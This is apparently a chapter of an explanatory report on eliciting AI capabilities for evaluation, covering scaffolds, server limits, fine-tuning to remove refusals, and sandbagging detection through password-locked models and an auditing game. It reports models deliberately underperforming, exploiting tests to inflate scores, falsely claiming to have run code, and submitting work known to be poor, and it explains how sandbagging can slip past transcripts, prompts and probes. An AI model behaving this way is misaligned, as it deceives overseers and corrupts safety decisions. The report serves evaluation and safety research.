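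But a developer's own scaffold doesn't always bring out more capability. METR (2026) compared two developers' scaffolds with its own general-purpose ones and repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before the agent takes one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

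Claude Code and Codex may have done no better because their designers expected a person to be watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case it needed more tokens than ReAct, but the result barely changed.

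On SWE-bench Pro, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model scored nearly ten points higher with Claude Code than with a standardized scaffold. An evaluator therefore has to try the developer's scaffold to find out whether it helps.

As a compromise, METR keeps a few general scaffolds and chooses among them for each model. In its early results, Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. This seems the best arrangement for comparing models, because it avoids handicapping a model with an unsuitable scaffold or favoring one with extensive extra tuning. The evaluator should choose the scaffold using the development set, since picking the higher of two test scores would partly reward luck.

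Even a small group of scaffolds is hard to maintain. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Terminal-Bench takes a simpler approach. According to Epoch AI, it reports every result for a particular combination of model and agent software, so readers at least know that the score isn't for the model alone.

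### What the server adds

Two evaluators using the same model and scaffold can get different scores because their servers differ. An agent in a coding test installs software, runs programs and checks the results, all of which take memory and processing power. If the agent briefly needs more memory than the server allows, the server may kill the program and end the attempt.

Anthropic measured this effect with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published the results in February 2026. It kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), there were six settings, from a strict limit at each task's specified amount to no limit. The score was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With the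 strict limit, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%.

According to a summary of the findings by ZenML, a software company, giving agents up to about three times the specified resources mostly prevented spurious failures. Resources beyond that helped agents solve tasks that they couldn't solve before. For example, an agent with plenty of memory can install a large software library instead of writing its own code. The stricter settings therefore partly tested whether the agent could use resources sparingly, which matters to some employers but hardly at all to an attacker who can rent a bigger machine.

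A six-point difference is more than enough to change a ranking. samsen-knowledge's *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* says readers should be skeptical of differences below three points when evaluators don't document their servers. The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with far more resources than they needed and then choosing limits that wouldn't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than its predecessor, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and overlong outputs.

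Faulty tasks can lower scores even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of the 19 agents they tested by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. Someone choosing between agents could therefore have used the faulty version without much harm, but a regulator comparing one agent with a fixed threshold could have made the wrong decision.

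Small improvements may also be luck. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt, runs the test once and gains two points can't tell whether the new prompt is better.

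### How scaffold work can overstate ability

In the hypothetical hacking evaluation, the second team raised the score from 35% to 47.5% by rewriting the prompt and improving the scaffold. If the team used the same 40 exercises to choose the changes and to measure the result, some of that gain may disappear on new exercises. For example, the new prompt might tell the model to examine the login page first, and many of these 40 websites might happen to have a faulty login page.

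Overfitting like this can happen even if nobody writes anything specific to the tasks. Suppose the team tries 20 new prompts, none of which makes any difference, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of three points. On average, the best of the 20 will look almost six points better than it is. Rerunning that prompt on fresh exercises would expose the error.

Some scaffolds contain hints. In a hacking test, a general checklist of common weaknesses is fair help because a professional attacker would have one. A checklist written by someone who has read the solutions gives unfair help, even if it doesn't name any exercise. The evaluator can ask whether an attacker could have written the hint before breaking in.

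People who step in during a run can also supply ability the model lacks. Four of the five interventions in the App Store trial by Kapoor and colleagues resemble repairs of spurious failures, since Apple's rules or a software crash caused them. The fifth dealt with mislaid login details. METR's guidelines list trouble using earlier information as a real failure, so an evaluator following them would have had to let a test run fail at that point.

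Counting a spurious failure as a success is the riskiest of the three treatments METR allows. After the second team improved its scaffold, its model solved 19 of the 40 exercises, one short of the threshold for stronger safeguards. Suppose two of the 21 failures were server crashes. Counting both as successes would raise the total to 21, over the threshold. But the model was solving only about half of the exercises, so there is a good chance it would have failed at least one of the two anyway. Running both again would take little effort and could give 19, 20 or 21. If the team can't run them again, it should report the result as a range from 19 to 21.

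Evaluators also have to look for spurious successes, such as wrong answers that a faulty grading program accepts. METR's guidelines are stricter about removing these than about fixing failures, because a developer that wants a low score has a reason to explain away its model's successes. The evaluator can change a task and run it again only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than the original human testers did. To prove that a model memorized an answer, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long passages that match a published solution word for word, rather than just a surprisingly good result.

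These rules make it hard to lower a score without good reason, but lowering it is sometimes justified. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers rejected the successes that came from exploiting the tests.

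## Deciding whether to fine-tune the model

An attacker with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, so an evaluator testing for danger has to decide whether to do the same. The hypothetical hacking model solved 24 of its 40 exercises without any training for the test.

### Three versions of the same model

Testing the released model exactly as customers get it takes the least effort. A company choosing a coding assistant should do this, because a refusal is as useless to it as a mistake. But in a test for danger, a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would soon uncover. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to publish, did on long-form questions about biological threats. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed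 the refusals and included biology, the model beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

The next option is a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse requests. Redwood Research calls this convenient because a developer can use the same model in many tests. To rely on it, the developer has to list the behaviors that might lower the model's score and ask whether each would also have appeared during helpful-only training. If so, the training has probably removed it. A reluctance to do harm should appear as long as the developer includes some dangerous requests during training. A behavior that appears only in the test would survive, and this could include deliberate underperformance.

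The most demanding option is to train the model on the dangerous task, or on one close to it. If five of the hacking model's 16 failures were refusals, a helpful-only version might solve as many as 29 exercises. Suppose the developer then trains that version on 200 similar exercises, and it solves 33.

| Version tested | What can still lower the score | What the evaluator needs | Best suited to |
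|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Refusals and untrained habits | An ordinary account | Choosing a product |
| Helpful-only | Weaknesses specific to the task | The developer's help, or the weights | Misuse through a chat window or API |
| Trained on the task | Poor training data, too little compute | Weights or a fine-tuning service, plus data and expertise | Weights that are public or easy to steal |

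### Demonstrations and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects examples of the task done well and adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually cheaper, but poor demonstrations can limit the score. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew how well each model could perform. High-quality demonstrations recovered nearly all the hidden performance on most tasks. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, produced a score above Llama-7B's own but below what the locked model could do. Anthropic had tested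 Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens any conclusions from that evaluation.

Human demonstrations cost more and can teach the model the wrong method. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to work like those experts might do worse than one that kept its own approach.

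Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own methods. It requires many tasks that can be graded reliably, and the model has to succeed at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. It suits hacking exercises, where software can check whether the agent got in, better than laboratory work, where nobody can grade thousands of attempts to grow a virus. If people grade the answers and can't tell good ones from merely convincing ones, the model may learn to exploit their mistakes. Computing can also be expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget.

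### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

Training a model before a test may create the ability that the evaluator wanted to measure. In the library task, practice on other office jobs can stop the model from quitting after four branches without teaching it anything about libraries. But training on records where "JF" means junior fiction gives the model a fact it lacked. The hacking model's improvement from 29 exercises to 33 could reflect ability it already had or ability that the training added.

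Improvement after fine-tuning could also come partly from abilities the model already had and partly from what it learned from the new examples. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) argues that a model is unlikely to lack every ability relevant to a new task after its initial training on a huge body of text. The practical question is therefore how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

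The number of examples needed is one clue to whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or drew out one it already had. In the password experiments, 512 demonstrations worked barely better than four. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

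Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Each training answer has a cost in bits, which is low if the model expected the answer and high if it didn't. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one in two costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 256 costs 8 bits. The evaluator adds up the costs as the model sees each example for the first time, then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost after training:

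excess description length = total cost during training − (number of examples × average cost of a new example after training)

Suppose two models both start at 8 bits per answer and reach 1 bit by the end of 100 examples. The first gets there after one example, so its total is 8 + 99 = 107 bits and its excess description length is 7 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 4.5 bits, so its total is 450 bits and its excess is 350 bits. Their final scores are the same, but the second model took 50 times as much information from the examples. The first probably knew how to do the task and only had to find out what the evaluator wanted. For example, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example is enough to show which kind the evaluator wants.

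As the evaluator adds examples, the excess per example falls steadily if training is revealing an ability, but it may rise at first if training is teaching one, because the model has to see many parts of a subject before it can answer new questions about it.

*Bits That Count* found that a single example could often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. The most persuasive evidence comes from experiments that controlled what the model knew. After being taught a skill such as multiplication, the model needed only roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much information to learn the related task.

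Researchers have so far tried the method mostly on small models and harmless subjects such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. The method can also miss the kind of learning that worries safety evaluators, because a rule that applies to 1% of the questions adds only about a hundredth as much to the average improvement as one that applies to all of them. If training taught the model the one step of an attack it had been missing, an evaluator might still conclude from the measurement that the model could already do the task before training.

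Evaluators can also check whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success on the same task after training would mean little. Success on different tasks is better evidence that the model didn't just memorize answers or learn a trick. But it doesn't prove that the model had the ability beforehand, because training can also teach a new skill that works on unfamiliar tasks.

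A third check is to give a weaker model the same training. If it improves just as much, the examples probably supplied the ability. If it improves much less, the stronger model may have had the ability already, or it may learn faster.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for finding hidden behaviors, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and updates only a random fraction of them. One of the test models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Updating 5% of the added weights produced 64% as much of this behavior as updating all of them. An earlier search had not found angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs in the model, and for these behaviors, updating 5% of the weights produced none of the effect of updating all of them.

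When Kane and colleagues updated all the added weights, the difference disappeared, because the model learned all three behaviors. The training that raises the score most can therefore also destroy the evidence of where the ability came from. An evaluator who wants to know both the highest score and the source of the ability needs a light training run as well as a heavy one. Kane and colleagues studied behaviors that models could already perform, so their results don't establish that the method works for abilities such as hacking. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

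### When the difference matters

An evaluator measuring competence needs to know what the training added. If the hacking model solved 33 exercises but learned how to solve four of them from the training data, the evaluator shouldn't credit those four to the original model, or compare the score of 33 with that of a model that had no such training.

If the goal is to bound misuse, all 33 count if an attacker could do the same training, because the attacker has no reason to care whether the ability was there before.

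Whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one still affects which attackers to worry about. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to do the first, while the second takes more information. If four examples are enough to make the model dangerous, an amateur might write them. If it takes 200 examples from professional hackers, the danger may be limited to organized groups until somebody publishes them. An evaluator should report the amount of data, the expertise needed to prepare it and the compute used alongside the score.

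How much of the capability comes from the fine-tuning examples also affects how much harm the developer can prevent by withholding the model. If nearly all of it comes from the examples, an attacker could fine-tune another open-weight model on them instead. The evaluator must also test other models to judge whether this would work.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this decision in 2025 while preparing to release gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. "High" is OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. The model card also addresses whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

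Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to make several versions of gpt-oss. In one, they removed only the refusals, and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They trained others further in biology with a web browser, or in hacking with a command line.

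For comparison, they used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold. In biology, they also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and used human experts' scores where available.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

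The hacking training made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and o3 still did better. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate ways of choosing the model's next action added at most four points. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking.

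OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model had not reached High capability in either area, and the company released gpt-oss.

This was a much harder test than checking whether the release version refused dangerous requests, but it doesn't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and that their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. A leading state agency could spend more than the seven-figure budget they assumed.

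The comparison with other open models was uneven because only gpt-oss received the extra training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's claim that the release added little risk. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the biology improvement came from the training data. Giving DeepSeek's model the same extra training would have helped to answer that.

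Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with the models already available. Several releases can each add only a little and together take open models past a dangerous level. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

The hacking result is also dated. Gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a poor agent, and newer models can work productively on hacking tasks for far longer. Extra training that barely helped gpt-oss could help a model that doesn't stop early.

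### What retraining could restore in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the open-weight Kimi K3 that was given much more computing power in its later training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recounts that the model became steadily better at hacking as that training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

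Moonshot measured the effect of cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with an internal test in which models exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version. K3 solved 33.3% and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

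The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so most of the hacking ability evidently came with general training.

An attacker could try to recover those 9.5 points by retraining the released model. The uncut version, a closely related model whose training included the missing material, reached 90.5%. An attacker who tried to build the best possible hacking model might score higher, since Moonshot wasn't trying to do that.

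It is harder to estimate how much the retraining would cost. A model that already solves 81% of the tasks has learned a lot about software flaws and might need only a few examples. If the cuts left it without particular techniques, the attacker would have to teach them. The gpt-oss study offers a partial precedent. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it first trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues thought this might mean that attackers couldn't gain much quickly by adding biology data back. Moonshot's cuts, however, did lower the score, so an attacker would have some lost capability to restore.

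To settle the question, a team would have to train the released weights on hacking tasks and report the score, the number of examples and the cost. Moonshot's two figures can't settle it because they compare versions that the company trained differently and don't cover retraining after release. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, after which any well-equipped group could run the experiment.

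K3 shows how much further training can change an open-weight model. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it in July 2026, the evaluators gave K3 initial access to a simulated network, and it completed the attack The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Three months later, Moonshot's further training had more than doubled the model's score on its exploit tasks, even with the cuts. Few attackers could match Moonshot's computing power or skill, but a well-funded state might, and it would have learned little about the capabilities it could eventually get from a test of K3 without further training.

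### Testing without access to the weights

An outside evaluator who can't download the weights may still be able to use a fine-tuning service, such as the ones from OpenAI and Tinker that Kane and colleagues name. If the provider blocks dangerous examples, the evaluator can train on harmless ones that require the same skills, such as long programming jobs or public hacking competitions. This can teach a model not to give up early, but it may not teach it specialist knowledge.

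If there is no such service, the evaluator can ask the developer for access to a helpful-only model or a version the developer has already trained on the dangerous subject. SecureBio's work on gpt-oss is a precedent for involving outsiders in testing a fine-tuned model. The evaluator could also write the training examples and have the developer run the training. The evaluator would then have some control over elicitation quality without receiving the weights, but would still have to trust the developer to train the model properly.

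Without the developer's help, evaluators are limited to prompts, tools, scaffolds and larger budgets. They can try to get past refusals by rewording requests and sampling more answers, as OpenAI did when it tested other companies' models. They should also count refusals separately from failed attempts, because a score that combines them hides how much the refusals might have lowered it. The hypothetical hacking model solved 24 of 40 tasks, refused five and failed 11, so a version without refusals could solve 24 to 29 under the same set-up.

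To estimate how much fine-tuning might improve a closed model, evaluators can fine-tune an open-weight model of similar ability and measure its gain on the same subject. The estimate is rough, and the gpt-oss tests showed that a gain in one subject is a poor predictor of the gain in another. Evaluators who have to rely on such an estimate should state that nobody has tested what the closed model could do if an attacker stole and retrained it.

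## Checking whether the model is underperforming on purpose

The hypothetical hacking model solved 24 of its 40 exercises, refused five and failed 11. It might have known how to solve some of the 11 and failed them on purpose, though an evaluator would normally assume that the exercises were too hard or the set-up too poor. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation "sandbagging".

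*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to measure because it means a model does worse than it could, and the evaluator may not know how well it could do. A model that can solve 24 exercises and a model that can solve 35 but stops at 24 get the same score.

### Four reasons for a low score

A model that sandbags on its own initiative has to recognize the test, have a reason to do badly, and fail convincingly. Redwood Research compares it to a prisoner who has little reason to try hard when the warden asks for an escape attempt to see how clever the prisoner is. A model might similarly work out that a high score on a hacking test would lead its developer to retrain or restrict it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* notes that most other worries about misaligned models (those whose aims differ from their developer's) involve a model that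 performs at least as well as an honest one. A sandbagging model performs worse, so people who look only for suspicious successes would miss it.

A developer can also cause a low score deliberately, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators. Developers can also do this by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse openly may lead it to give worse answers without saying so.

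An honest developer's safeguards can also make a model look less capable in a test. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users whenever this happened. An outsider who tested Fable's biology skills through the public product would have measured Opus instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable also mentions safeguards on the development of advanced language models, so anyone testing Fable's skill at AI research should check whether those safeguards lower its score.

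Refusals are easier to handle because the evaluator can see them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals on some tests as successes to get a cautious upper bound. This can overstate the model's ability, since it may refuse a task it couldn't have done. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* attributes Astra's few large gains on those tests mostly to counting refusals this way.

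A model can underperform without any strategy behind it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Redwood Research adds that a model trained on human writing may answer as a typical person would, even when it could do better.

All four lower the score, so an evaluator who only wants an upper bound on danger could treat them alike, but they have different implications for the rest of the evaluation. A lazy model needs a better prompt. A model that sandbags on a hacking test may also have behaved well in its other safety tests only because it recognized them as tests. A developer who rigs one test probably can't be trusted on its other results.

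### Why a fixed test is the most exposed

In a capped evaluation, the evaluator runs the model once in a single set-up, often one the developer has known about for months, so a hidden ability has only one chance to appear. A developer who wanted a low score would only have to make the model fail under those conditions. The model may also recognize a standard test more easily, particularly if its training data described it.

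Sandbagging would also distort the comparisons that capping is meant to protect. If this year's model underperformed on purpose and last year's didn't, testing both with the same set-up would make it look as if progress had stopped.

More elicitation effort fixes some underperformance. A rewritten prompt can fix weak effort by the model and some refusals, and a helpful-only model should fix most of the rest. A larger token budget does much less against sandbagging, because a model can fail on purpose with 50 million tokens as easily as with 2.5 million. The larger budget could even mislead the evaluator, since the capability curve would level off as it does when a model reaches its real limit.

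Fine-tuning is more promising because it changes the model directly and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. To find out whether it works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know.

### Models that hide an ability until they see a password

In early experiments, researchers told models to underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarizes them as concluding that a model, or the people who control it, can shape its scores almost at will.

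The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. These models allow a stricter test of elicitation. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. In the programming experiments, for example, a model with seven billion parameters imitated one with about one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, as an evaluator would have to.

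The researchers did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code, and ran a toy experiment with chains of simple functions. When answers were long, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations in one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and when the researchers had locked both mathematics and programming, demonstrations in either could unlock both. Training on a subject that the researchers hadn't locked was much less effective.

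Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the locked model's ability to program and to explain faults. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved a problem.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, made the test harder by adding models locked with a method called circuit-breaking. Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's answers, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it works) failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model.

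The result supports using fine-tuning whenever possible. It also means that an evaluator who uses a clever prompt to reveal a model's ability on multiple-choice questions can't assume the same approach would reveal its programming ability. The dangerous tasks that matter most, such as breaking into a network, are more like programming.

Researchers are still looking for methods that need no demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) starts with a prefill, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer. This partly recovers the hidden ability. The evaluator then compares the model's internal activity with and without the prefill to find the parts of the model that may be suppressing that ability.

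### The auditing game

The researchers in all these experiments knew which models were hiding something, but an evaluator doesn't, and also has to avoid accusing an honest model. Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic therefore split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to decide which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

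The rules made sure there was a right answer. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher on some task when it received its password. A harmless model could score at most five points below the model it came from. The red team could also give any model strange but harmless habits, to see whether the blue team would mistake them for signs of sandbagging. The tasks included common-sense reasoning, programming, hacking, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe.

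The blue team first had a total of 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train the models. It then had another 80 hours in which it could train them. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless one was. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

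| Model | What it was | Before training | After training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small, weak model | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

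Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", even though Cedar was sandbagging.

Transcripts misled the blue team because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's ordinary mistakes. Honest mistakes also looked deliberate. An AI tool for reading transcripts suggested that Baobab had aimed for its score of 49.9% to seem neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already knew to be harmless, but the red team had added layers that did nothing, so it seemed much larger. The blue team became suspicious when it did worse than they expected from a model of that size.

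Prompting didn't help much either. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and some harmless models improved more than Cedar. The best method before training was a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's odd behavior, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

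Training made the biggest difference. The blue team repeatedly trained each model on one correct solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus, except for Yew, which it had no time to train. Cedar's scores rose by roughly as much as it had been underperforming. Training on a hacking solution would have exposed Oak too, since a single demonstration of a hacking task later raised its hacking score by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try this. It had trained Oak on other tasks, seen no improvement in hacking, and wrongly concluded that Oak was probably harmless.

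Improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions after one demonstration. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and the demonstration gave them a winning sequence of moves. Even Oak's gain of about 35 points was far more than the 13 its password added, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging.

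Taylor and colleagues recommend that evaluators train away possible sandbagging without first trying to prove that it exists. This makes sense for a safety threshold, because the developer needs safeguards for what the trained model can do, whatever the reason it scored lower before training. Proof still matters to a regulator who suspects the developer of cheating, or to researchers who want to know whether models have begun to deceive them.

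Two other techniques have similar problems. One adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt the sandbagging more than the ability. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 times on other tasks, a difference too small to rely on.

The other technique comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Somebody who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and would get ten or fewer less than once in a thousand tries. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that were told to underperform. The models favored certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. An evaluator can check for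 that by shuffling the options, though a more capable model might not leave such an obvious pattern.

The game had only one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same original, so it can't show how often an evaluator would catch a sandbagging model. For *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 follow-up, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how auditing might get harder. They examined five sources of evidence: a model's behavior, its written reasoning, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that encourages honesty.

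### How far artificial models stand in for real ones

The auditing game is most realistic as a test of catching a dishonest developer, who could train a model to underperform just as the red team did. The blue team's failure without training access suggests that outside evaluators might not notice.

It is less clear what password-locked models reveal about a model that decides to sandbag for its own reasons. A locked model follows a simple rule that its developers trained into it, and it may have no notion that it is deceiving anyone. A model that sandbags on its own initiative would have to work out when to do so, on which tasks, and how badly to perform. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might be easier to catch, because it might write down some of that reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt to the evaluator's methods.

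Fine-tuning's successes may therefore be too encouraging. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do well when given the password, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. To check whether their way of adding the lock mattered, they trained some very small models to hide an ability from the beginning instead of adding the lock later. Those models needed two to four times as many demonstrations, though the total was still small.

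A technique can also seem to work for the wrong reason. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports that training restored the performance of models given written instructions to sandbag, but did so by damaging their general ability to follow those instructions. The training hadn't made the models less inclined to sandbag, so it might have no effect on a model that sandbags without instructions.

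Redwood Research is more optimistic about what models deliberately built to underperform can show. If training removes underperformance because it gets a worse result, the original cause shouldn't matter much. Researchers can test this by building models that underperform in many different ways. If fine-tuning restores all of them, that is evidence it would also work on a model that nobody designed to sandbag. But researchers can only run this check for abilities they already know how to bring out. For an ability nobody has seen, they have no true score to compare with the recovered one.

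### Three claims behind fine-tuning

Redwood Research separates the case for fine-tuning into claims that an evaluator can check. An evaluator who matches the effort of human attackers can compare people, hours and skills. No such comparison is possible for a model that may be hiding something, so the evaluator has to argue that training would have removed the problem. That requires three things to be true:

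1. A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalizes underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalizes.

The first claim can fail if there are too few tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. If there are 200 tasks, split the same way, and the model sandbags on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are in the test set is less than one in a million. But few evaluators have 200 realistic tasks for something as specialized as growing a virus.

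The claim can also fail because the evaluator made the training and test sets different on purpose. Evaluators often do this so that training doesn't teach the answers, but the model may then sandbag only on the kind of task in the test set. Oak sandbagged this way, and training on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. Removing sandbagging therefore conflicts with finding out what the model already knew. For a bound on misuse, it seems better to train on tasks very close to the test and accept that the score may include something the model learned in training.

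Demonstrations can differ from the test in a less obvious way, because somebody else wrote them, while in the test the model continues its own text. The model may be able to tell the difference. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model writing irregularly within each demonstration, or using reinforcement learning, where the model writes everything itself.

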